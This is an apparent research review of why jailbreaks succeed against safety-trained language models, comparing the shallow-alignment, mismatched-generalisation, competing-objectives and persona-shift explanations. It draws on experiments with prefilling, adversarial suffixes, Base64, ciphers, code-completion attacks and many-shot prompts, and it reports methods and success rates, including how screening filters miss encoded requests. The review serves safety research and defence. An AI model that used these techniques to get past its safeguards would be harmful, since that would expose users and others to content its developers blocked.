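# Jailbreaks that the early-token explanation of safety failure does not cover well

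## The early-token explanation and what it predicts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gave one of the most influential explanations of why jailbreaks work. Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's reply, a condition they call "shallow safety alignment". If an attack keeps the reply from opening with a refusal, they argued, little remains to stop the model from producing the rest.

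The explanation fits attacks that tamper with the start of the reply, but many jailbreaks do not obviously do that. Some hide the request in a cipher or put it in a language with little training text. Others surround it with example dialogues or a fictional character, or work up to it over several turns. In other cases, the reply starts harmlessly and turns harmful later. The paper offers its explanation for various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities".

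### From next token to refusal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write a reply, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and whatever reply text already stands there. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

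p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor takes the earlier tokens as given, whether the model produced them or someone else typed them in. Prefilling relies on this, since a user fixes the first tokens of the reply and the model has to continue from them.

Developers train such a model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Further training, on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, turns it into an aligned model that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train models to treat every request as either safe or unsafe, complying fully with safe requests and flatly refusing unsafe ones.

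Refusals learned in this way are formulaic. When Qi and colleagues gave harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small aligned model from Meta, 96.1% of the replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For Google's comparable Gemma model, 96.7% opened with "I am unable". The experiments suggest that these opening words are mostly what keeps the rest of the reply safe.

### What the experiments found

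Most of the experiments tested models on HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. A reply with a lower score was therefore not necessarily a full refusal.

In the reverse of an attack, Qi and colleagues made base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with a refusal phrase. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests without a fixed opening, 16.4% when its replies started with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they started with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models are trained on a great deal of human text, in which people who begin by declining seldom go on to comply. Safety training could therefore get nearly all of its effect by making a few opening words more likely,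 without changing anything that comes after them.

To find out whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared aligned and base models token by token. Their measure was KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

The divergence is zero where two models make identical predictions. For example, suppose that at the first position the aligned model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.30, and treat all other tokens as one. The divergence is then 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.70), or about 1.14. If at the twentieth position the two models give that word 0.02 and 0.03, the divergence is about 0.002.

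Qi and colleagues compared the models on harmful replies generated with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both model families, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful reply was under way, the aligned model predicted the next words much as the base model did. One likely reason is that human demonstrators hardly ever write an answer that starts to help and then breaks off. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to the influence of text already written on what follows. As the paper itself points out, KL divergence shows that two models differ, but not whether the difference makes either of them safer.

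Prefilling is a more direct test. The researchers fixed the opening tokens of each harmful reply as the start of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer and let the model continue. Without prefilling, the model gave almost no harmful replies. With 5 tokens fixed, 42.1% of the continuations were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% were. The rate then levelled off and fell slightly, to 47.9% at 160 tokens. About half of the requests still did not lead to a reply with the top harmfulness score, so even this model had some protection at later tokens.

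If safety fails because safety training affects only the first few tokens, training that reaches further should fix it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a method that can be called recovery training. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful reply and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse normally. Otherwise, they cut the harmful reply off after a random number of tokens, between 1 and 100, and trained the model to continue the fragment with a refusal. These examples are incoherent because the refusal starts mid-sentence, so they would rarely appear in ordinary training data. Qi and colleagues also trained the model on a larger set of ordinary requests, paired with its own earlier answers, which kept it useful.

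After this training, prefilling with 5 tokens succeeded in 2.8% of cases and prefilling with 40 tokens in 4.5%. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures general usefulness by comparing a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training protected against prefills up to about the length of the fragments used. In a variant with fragments of 5 tokens or fewer, a 5-token prefill succeeded in 3.0% of cases and a 40-token prefill in 41.8%.

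### The argument as arithmetic

The paper puts the idea in one line of algebra. Let h be a harmful reply, h₁ its first token and "rest" everything after it. Then

p(h|x) = p(h₁|x) × p(rest|x, h₁).

The probability of a harmful reply is the product of an opening factor, p(h₁|x), and a continuation factor, p(rest|x, h₁). Training can make this product tiny by shrinking the opening factor alone. In the paper's extreme case, the opening factor is 0 and the continuation factor is 1, so the model never starts a harmful reply but would always finish one if given the opening.

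The numbers in the following table are invented, but they show how the pieces fit.

| Situation | Opening factor | Continuation factor | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, plain request | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Aligned model, opening prefilled | 1 (fixed by the attacker) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recovery-trained model, plain request | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Recovery-trained model, opening prefilled | 1 (fixed by the attacker) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
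| Aligned model, request not recognised as harmful | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |

The early-token explanation is most convincing for prefilling. Prefilling makes a harmful reply a hundred times more likely than a plain request does, and recovery training reverses most of that increase by lowering the continuation factor.

In the bottom row, nobody has fixed or altered the first token. The context leads the model to treat the request as ordinary, so it starts to answer as it would any other. The product is nearly as high as under prefilling, and a transcript would look much the same, with no refusal at the top and harmful content below, but here the attack had no opening refusal to displace.

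Yuan and colleagues give a real case of this kind. They asked o3, an OpenAI model that had gone through refusal training, the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two different wordings. The model answered the neutral wording in full but refused the more suspicious one in a single sentence. In its written reasoning, it treated the neutral version as a design calculation, but went straight to the rules on weapons for the suspicious version. One pair of prompts can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a model can open with compliance simply because of how it has read the request.

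OpenAI responded by changing what the training rewards, a remedy that has nothing to do with the first few tokens. For GPT-5, the reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1 and each based on the answer actually given. A dangerous answer receives no reward however helpful it is, while a general answer without the dangerous detail can still receive some. On the neutral wording, GPT-5 withheld the specific figures and offered general safety guidance.

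### The attacks it claims to cover

Qi and colleagues apply their explanation to four types of attack, of which prefilling is the clearest case. Adversarial suffixes are strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that an optimisation program finds and adds to the end of a request. The program usually searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening phrase as likely as possible, so it targets the opening factor by design. Changed sampling settings alter how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities. With enough draws under enough settings, some replies will happen not to start with a refusal, and the attacker keeps the most harmful one.

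Fine-tuning, the fourth type, is not strictly a jailbreak as this report uses the term, because the attacker retrains the model instead of writing an input. It still supplies some of the best evidence for the early-token explanation. Six small training updates on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first tokens. The researchers then changed the training rule so that predictions for the first five tokens had to stay close to the original model's, while those for later tokens could change almost freely. With this rule, full fine-tuning on the harmful examples ended at a success rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A loose constraint at every position only reduced the rate to 86.2%.

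Recovery training gives a more mixed picture across the four.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before recovery training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, requests from the AdvBench test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
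| Changed sampling settings, requests from the MaliciousInstruct test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Prefilling attacks almost stop working against the recovery-trained model. Adversarial suffixes remain half as effective on the HEx-PHI requests, although they are supposed to exploit the same weakness. Part of their remaining success may come from the test itself, because the researchers optimised new suffixes against the recovery-trained model and reported the best three of ten runs. The suffixes may also do something besides making an agreeable opening more likely. These figures cannot separate the two explanations.

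These results come from small models from 2023 and 2024, but the prefilling result has held up on later models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. In their tests, recovery training also became less effective as the harmful text grew longer. After 500 tokens of harmful text, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 model returned to a refusal in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the same model without the training. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, used prefilling to get harmful replies from every current model with downloadable weights that they attacked, though some reasoning models resisted generic prefills better than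 the rest.

Some developers now block prefilled replies. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 does not support them, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 return an error when a request contains one. Newer training methods also change the early-token pattern itself. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and on safety data their KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) writes an assessment before committing to a decision, and the divergence produced by its training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. Shallow alignment therefore seems to result from particular, though common, training methods, so an explanation that relies on it must be rechecked for each generation of models.

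### A weak reading and a strong one

People who cite the early-token explanation do not always mean the same thing by it. A weak reading is that a successful jailbreak usually lacks an opening refusal. This is nearly trivial, because a reply that delivers harmful content has usually not begun by declining to deliver it. It is equally true of the forced opening and the unrecognised request in the invented table, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

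On a strong reading, the attack works because it displaces a refusal that the model would otherwise have given and that would have kept the rest of the reply safe. For prefilling and fine-tuning, the evidence for this claim is good, because experimenters changed the opening and the outcome changed too. That evidence is not enough to extend the claim to every jailbreak. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, makes a related point about studies that trace refusal to a few components inside a model. These studies support the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but they do not establish that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

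The strong reading is falsifiable. It predicts that while a model complies with a harmful request, its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, still differ from those in harmless cases in a way that a simple classifier, called a probe, can detect. Evidence from prefilling supports this prediction. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and trained probes on the activations at that point. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless continuations with more than 99.5% accuracy and still worked after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. In well-aligned models, inserting the marker often restored refusal.

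In the same work, however, a two-dimensional projection of one Llama model's activations showed harmful and harmless conversations mixed together just after the prompt and separating only as the reply grew longer. A model's activations may therefore reflect harm in text it has already written without having reflected harm in the request. The strong reading depends on the request, because an opening refusal has to come before any harmful text exists.

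The early-token explanation also predicts that jailbreaks work by changing the opening of the reply. An attack should lower the probability of the usual refusal words, and putting those words back should restore a safe reply. A jailbreak that leaves the opening unchanged but makes the reply harmful later on would be evidence against the explanation.

The remaining prediction, that recovery training repairs the failure, is the easiest to test and the easiest to over-interpret. For the unrecognised request in the invented table, if the model detects the harm once the harmful words appear in its own reply, recovery training could lower the continuation factor from 0.90 to 0.05, and the product would drop from 0.855 to about 0.05. The repair would succeed even though no refusal had been displaced. If the model does not detect the harm, nothing improves. A failed repair is therefore evidence against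 the strong reading, while a successful one is only compatible with it. The paper's appendix tests the recovery-trained model on a few unfamiliar kinds of input and reports only a partial repair for requests disguised as programming tasks.

### Rival explanations

Two of the main alternatives are older than the early-token explanation. In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called mismatched generalisation and competing objectives.

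Mismatched generalisation is a failure in which the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not reach. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read an unusual format and follow instructions in it without ever having practised refusal there. Nothing in its training makes it refuse such input, so the opening factor in the algebra is high from the start. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow with scale, because each new ability adds a new kind of input to defend. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Practice at recovering from a bad opening would help only if the model could recognise the harm in its own output.

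Competing objectives is a failure in which one trained goal, such as following instructions, outweighs the trained goal of refusing harmful requests. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. When told to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, the model gave harmful replies to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when told to open with a plain greeting. A list of rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals led to harmful replies for 25% of the requests, and the reversed rules led to none. The sample is small, with 22% representing seven requests, but the differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

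The early-token explanation is also meant to cover these attacks, since they target the opening of the reply. The two accounts are compatible here. According to Wei and colleagues, the model writes the harmless-looking phrase because its training penalises refusing harmless instructions, and pretraining then makes a refusal unlikely after such a phrase. Qi and colleagues explain why the model does not correct the mistake later in the reply. The accounts differ on attacks that do not work through the opening, because in Wei and colleagues' account a strong enough competing goal could outweigh refusal at any point in a reply. They also differ on the remedy. Wei and colleagues thought that the conflict lay in the training objective itself, and that more data and larger models would therefore not remove it.

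Persona shift is the newest rival explanation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. A model that can infer who is speaking can predict the next words better, so pretraining plausibly teaches models to imitate many speakers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises Marks and colleagues' Persona Selection Model, in which a model learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and other agents, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies how reliably a model stays in that role. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B's activations moved away from the Assistant while it talked with a simulated user in emotional distress.

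A persona shift is a change, caused by the context, in the character whose words the model is predicting. A jailbreak that works this way removes the refusal because the new character would not refuse. A probe may still detect the harm clearly, as the early-token explanation also predicts, but restoring a few opening words would not address the change of character. The idea's flexibility is both an attraction and a weakness. A prefilled reply that begins by agreeing to help with a crime is also evidence about who is speaking, so an advocate of persona shift could claim that it explains prefilling too. *Story Imprinting* itself gives a reason for caution. It trained models on stories about human characters and found that arbitrary quirks, such as bringing up crows after an unrelated cue, carried over to the Assistant. It questions whether such quirks belong to any coherent persona from pretraining.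 Without a measurement of the character that is independent of the jailbreak's success, persona shift explains very little.

### Three questions for each kind of jailbreak

The explanations overlap too much for anyone to choose between them from a transcript, but they imply different answers to three questions that can be asked about any jailbreak.

A missing refusal does not show whether the model registered the request as harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which models encoded harmfulness and refusal separately, and a later study that divided refusal into recognition and execution. A model can therefore recognise a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. If probes find no sign of harm at the end of the request, mismatched generalisation is the first explanation to consider. If they find a clear sign, the model has the information but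 something has prevented it from leading to a refusal.

To tell which character the model is playing, we need evidence from its activations or from its behaviour on other topics in the same conversation. A model that has left the Assistant's role should also change its tone and opinions on harmless questions, so a persona shift is hard to defend as an explanation if only the answer to the harmful request has changed.

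One question is where in the output the harm begins. If it begins with the first words, replacing the usual refusal, all the explanations remain possible, and the other two questions are needed to choose between them. If the model opens as it normally would and the harmful content comes hundreds of tokens later, a change to the opening cannot be the whole cause.

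## Requests written as code or cipher

Some jailbreaks write a harmful request in a form such as a cipher, a computer encoding or an unfinished program. These attacks can work without manipulating the first words of the reply. If the model can read the text but has not learned to refuse requests in that form, it starts answering as it would any other request.

Models can read encoded requests because their pretraining data is so broad. Web pages and code contain many strings in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Decoding these strings helps a model predict the surrounding text, so a large enough model can learn to do so without being deliberately taught. But few people writing safety training examples would think to ask a dangerous question in Base64. Wei and colleagues had to infer this gap between pretraining and safety training from how models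 behaved, because the strongest models of 2023 were proprietary.

### The first experiments with encoded requests

They tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an answer to the harmful request, or unclear. The unclear label matters for encoded requests because it covers replies from a model that has not understood the input.

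| Form of the request | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: unclear | Claude v1.3: harmful | Claude v1.3: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |

When requests and replies were both in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the 32 requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. The attack rarely worked because the model could not follow it. It did work on GPT-4, even though OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

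Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply. On GPT-4, that conclusion rests on a difference of one harmful reply, with three when only the request was encoded and two when only the reply was. On Claude the order is reversed, with none for the request and one for the reply. The evidence is much clearer that encoding both does more than encoding either alone. Wei and colleagues took the effect of an encoded reply as a sign that the opening of the reply guides refusal. The usual refusal words are different strings of characters in Base64, and the model may be less likely to produce them. The early-token explanation may therefore partly explain even the standard example of mismatched generalisation.

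The strongest attacks combined Base64 with instructions about how the reply should begin and which words it should avoid. On a second set of 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the best combination worked on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. The researchers did not test Base64 alone on this larger set, so the evidence for encoding by itself is 11 harmful replies from one model and 12 from the other.

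### Ciphers and unfinished programs

A month later, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, held whole exchanges in cipher. Their prompts explained the cipher and gave three examples of harmful exchanges written in it. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no sensible replies in Morse code or in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 produced sensible replies 86% of the time in Morse and 94% of the time in the Caesar cipher. On 199 requests about crime, 55.3% of its replies in Morse and 73.4% of those in the Caesar cipher were unsafe. With harmful examples in plain English and no cipher, 1.0% of its replies were unsafe.

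Much of the effect came from the harmful examples, however. In a third encoding, which writes each letter as a number, GPT-4's unsafe replies fell from 68.3% to 6.5% when the researchers removed the examples, and to 2.0% when they replaced them with harmless ones. With harmless examples, 39.7% of replies in Morse and 25.6% in the Caesar cipher were still unsafe. The results with harmless examples are better estimates of the encoding's own effect, because the model could still learn the cipher from the examples but saw no harmful behavior in them. These results vary widely between encodings, so they don't support a general claim that ciphers defeat safety training, even for GPT-4 in 2023.

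*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turned each request into a program for the model to complete. The program held the request as data, and the model had to recover it and fill in the answer. Ren and colleagues tried three versions on eight models with 520 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Every model gave harmful answers to at least 80% of the requests under the version most effective against it. The average success rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the versions looked less like ordinary language. Ren and colleagues attribute this rise to the input's growing distance from the safety training data.

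Llama-2-7B-Chat, the small model in which Qi and colleagues studied the early-token pattern, followed that trend only up to a point. Its attack success rate rose from 33% to 88%, then fell to 54% on the version least like ordinary language. The attack works only if the model can still understand the unfamiliar input, and the smaller models had trouble working out the task in that version. They tended to mistake the first word of the request for the whole request.

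### What recovery training repaired

Qi and colleagues ran the most direct test of the early-token explanation on requests written as code or cipher, in a small experiment reported in an appendix. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start. The code attack's success rate fell from 82.5% to 53.5%. Self-Cipher, an attack from the cipher study, had a success rate of 0% both times, and the rate for a set of jailbreak prompts shared online fell from 4.0% to 0%.

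Recovery training thus removed about a third of the code attack's success, compared with more than nine-tenths of the success of a 5-token prefill. If the model's only problem were that it could not stop once it had started, the two should have fallen by similar proportions. But the recovery examples stopped partway through harmful answers to ordinary requests, so the model may not have learned to stop partway through a program. A defender of the early-token explanation could fairly ask for the experiment to be repeated with recovery examples written as code.

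The improvement of 29 percentage points is just as hard to interpret. The model may have detected the harm once the decoded words appeared in its own output. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) distinguishes a model's ability to refuse an encoded request from its ability to stay safe after decoding one, and recovery training targets the second. But half of the safety examples in Qi and colleagues' training were ordinary refusals with no harmful start, and these could have made the model more likely to refuse at the outset. We would need a third model, trained on the ordinary refusals alone, to tell these two explanations apart.

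A small model's inability to read ciphers does not explain the zeros for Self-Cipher, because that prompt contains no cipher. It tells the model that it is an expert in an unspecified code, then gives the harmful examples and the request in ordinary language. The explanation does hold for real ciphers, where Yuan, Jiao and colleagues got no valid replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat in the Caesar cipher and only 6% in the number encoding. In the same study, the model gave valid replies to the Self-Cipher prompt 80% of the time and unsafe ones 16% of the time. Ren and colleagues, with other requests, also measured 0% for Self-Cipher.

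The model in Qi and colleagues' test was therefore already resisting Self-Cipher, for reasons other than an inability to read it, so recovery training had no failure to correct. The prompts shared online also rarely succeeded before the training. Of the three results, only the one for the code attack is informative about disguised requests. Qi and colleagues make limited claims for the experiment themselves. They present it as further support for deeper safety training and state that their version is "not meant to address all possible jailbreak attacks", a goal they call fundamentally hard.

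### Whether vulnerability follows ability

Mismatched generalisation predicts that a model will become vulnerable to requests in a given encoding once it can read the encoding, and that the vulnerability will shrink once safety training covers it.

The 2023 results fit the first prediction well, and newer ones are mostly consistent with it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its models could decode ROT13 and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either, so the researchers dropped those tests as meaningless. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could read Base64, and about a fifth of their replies to 150 encoded requests were harmful. When the researchers removed some of these models' weights, the share fell to 2% to 3%. A change inside the model can apparently protect it against encoded requests without any safety data in that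 encoding.

In the code study, the version of the attack closest to ordinary language succeeded on 93% of requests with CodeLlama-70B and 40% with Llama-2-70B, the model that was trained further on code to make CodeLlama. This comparison is harder to interpret because the extra training made the model better at code but may also have weakened its refusals in general. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless tasks, such as summarising conversations, can have this effect.

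The evidence for the second prediction is more circumstantial. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but it still answered more than a third of the Base64 requests. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) found a similar contrast within encodings. They compared eleven published encodings with new codes that they invented and taught to the model inside the prompt. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published encodings failed on all 50 requests in one test set, even counting a success if any of the eleven worked, while the new codes succeeded on 94% within nine tries. On a larger set of 320 requests, the published encodings succeeded on 20.9% and the new codes on 86.3%.

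We would expect this result if Anthropic had trained its models on the published encodings, but the experiment doesn't show what the training data contained. The new codes also came with many worked examples, which could have separately affected the results. Huang and colleagues found that the attack became weaker when a code was close to plain English or too hard for the model to use, and that more capable models were vulnerable to harder codes. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models still refuse harmful requests in lightly scrambled text, up to a level of difficulty that varies by model. Safety training evidently extends somewhat beyond ordinary language.

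Refusing an encoded request does not prove that a model has recognized it as harmful, though. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then with the letters replaced by look-alike characters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both. A test with only harmful requests would have shown an improvement, even though the model no longer distinguished between the two. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones in look-alike characters, so its refusals still depended largely on the content.

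A second set of substitute letters gave more familiar results. Three of the models could read these letters perfectly, and their refusals of harmful requests fell to 86%, 59% and 44%, from 92% or more in plain text. The fourth could not read them and refused everything. A model that doesn't refuse may not give a useful harmful answer, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues report no figures for harmful answers because the automatic judge they tried also flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless plain-text requests. Still, the refusals follow the pattern that the first prediction describes.

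They also followed one model, Tülu 3, through three published stages of training after pretraining. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 points in look-alike characters. Training therefore helped about as much with the unfamiliar characters as with plain text, which a strict version of mismatched generalisation would not predict. But it barely reduced the model's disadvantage on encoded requests, which went from about 35 points to about 34. None of these experiments properly tested the second prediction, which would require adding encoded requests to the safety data of one model and leaving them out for an otherwise identical model.

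*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, April 2025) sorts attacks by the part of the training data whose limits they exploit. It treats as settled that ciphers belong under mismatched generalisation of the input. More surprisingly, it places prefilling under mismatched generalisation of the output, on the grounds that safety training covers the harmful request but not a reply that somebody has already begun. If this is right, shallow safety alignment is one more gap in what the training data covers, and recovery training works by filling it. The taxonomy is an argument about how to group attacks and includes no new experiments, but it shows that the two explanations are less opposed than they sound.

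### Safety as sophisticated as the model

Base64 also shows why Wei and colleagues wanted safety mechanisms to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Developers often add a separate, cheaper model that screens requests and replies. If that model cannot read Base64, it cannot flag requests or replies written in it, and human reviewers have the same problem. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, but Wei and colleagues thought a successor might, and its filters would then have to read ROT13 too.

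*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), by Zhang, Feng and a partly different set of colleagues, tested two such screening models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests under each of 19 encodings. Neither blocked more than 2 in 100 on genuine ciphers. The paper also cites Fairoze and colleagues, who argued from an impossibility result that no filter running much faster than the main model can catch every adversarial prompt, and then built prompts that got past four commercial systems and fourteen open ones. This strongly supports the need for filters to match the main model's capability, at least where the filter is the only defence. A study by Xin and colleagues, also cited in the paper, is more reassuring. It found that when filters checked both the request and the reply, at least one of them caught nearly every jailbreak tested.

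Being able to read the input may not be enough. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a probe to recognise harmful content in the screening models' activations on plain text, then applied it unchanged to encoded text. When invisible characters were inserted between the letters, one model passed 8 requests in 100 as safe even though the probe found harmful content in its activations, and the other model passed 7. Improving the models' ability to read encoded text would not help with these requests, because the models need to act on what they have already read. The counts were 17 and 23 before the researchers excluded requests that the probe had seen in training, which shows how easily such a probe's results can be inflated. The researchers could not get any reliable probe results for real ciphers.

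The same measurement on the main model would help show whether it detects the harm in an encoded request. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to explain their refusal results with probes, but withdrew the explanation after finding that one probe had learned to recognise individual requests.

### A model with another task to do

Competing objectives may also contribute to these jailbreaks, alongside mismatched generalisation. An encoded request includes a task, such as decoding a message or completing a program, and training rewards the model for doing such tasks well. On this view, the goal of finishing the task outweighs the goal of refusing.

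Ren and colleagues suggest that training on code biases models towards completing programs, and that this bias can override safety. They tested this by placing a harmless, well-known algorithm in front of the attack. Success on 50 requests rose from 32% to 42% for one version of GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% for Claude 2. The same algorithm had no effect in front of a plain request. The result is suggestive, but the extra code made the input look less like anything in the safety data, so mismatched generalisation would also explain the rise.

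Shida, Imai and Kansa run into the same difficulty in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026). They start from research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If that holds for safety training, a trained model can still produce harmful content but is less likely to. They attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with combinations of known techniques, none of which involved encoding. One technique alone obtained harmful content in one of seven categories (14.3%). Adding a harmless extra task raised this to five categories (71.4%), and adding a third technique raised it no further.

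Shida and colleagues describe the attack as one that "makes the model too busy to remember the rules". They also present it as evidence for mismatched generalisation, because safety training may cover each technique and still miss the combinations. Both explanations fit the results, but the results are limited. They are counts of categories, and only one of the three techniques has a separate result. The study also doesn't measure how busy the model was. It does show that adding a task can make an attack much more effective even when the request is perfectly readable, which counts against attributing the success of ciphers to unfamiliar characters alone.

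The best check on the idea that a decoding task distracts a model from refusing comes from a control that Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran for another purpose. They used the prompt that announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it, but left the request in plain text. If the instruction alone were enough to distract a model, refusals of harmful requests should have dropped. They stayed within one percentage point of the plain-text rate on Qwen2.5-7B and rose on the other three models, in one case from 37% to 60%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. The models had nothing to decode in this test, so actual decoding might still prevent a refusal. Testing that would require varying the amount of decoding work while keeping the input equally familiar, but in every experiment so far the harder codes have also been less familiar.

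## Prompts filled with many example dialogues

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists several English words with their French translations, the model will usually translate the next English word too, without being told to. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model isn't trained on the examples, so its weights stay the same and the effect ends with the conversation.

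Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability against safety training. The attacker fills a long prompt with dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. Unlike with ciphers, there is no doubt that the model can read the input, because everything is in plain language.

### The attack on Claude 2.0 and other models

Anil, Durmus and colleagues described the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). It had only just become practical, because the longest prompt a model could accept had grown during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

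The researchers used a model without harmlessness training to write hundreds of harmful questions and answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and put the target request last. The model under attack received the whole conversation as a single message. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and some also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

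According to the paper's summary of its results on Claude 2.0, the attack does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. The detailed figures for harmful requests, which go up to 205 examples, show a more gradual rise in success.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
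| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Other behaviour changed with fewer examples. In one test, the examples showed an assistant insulting a user who asked harmless questions, and about 8 were enough to make Claude 2.0 do the same more than half the time. In another, which used yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time after around 128 examples.

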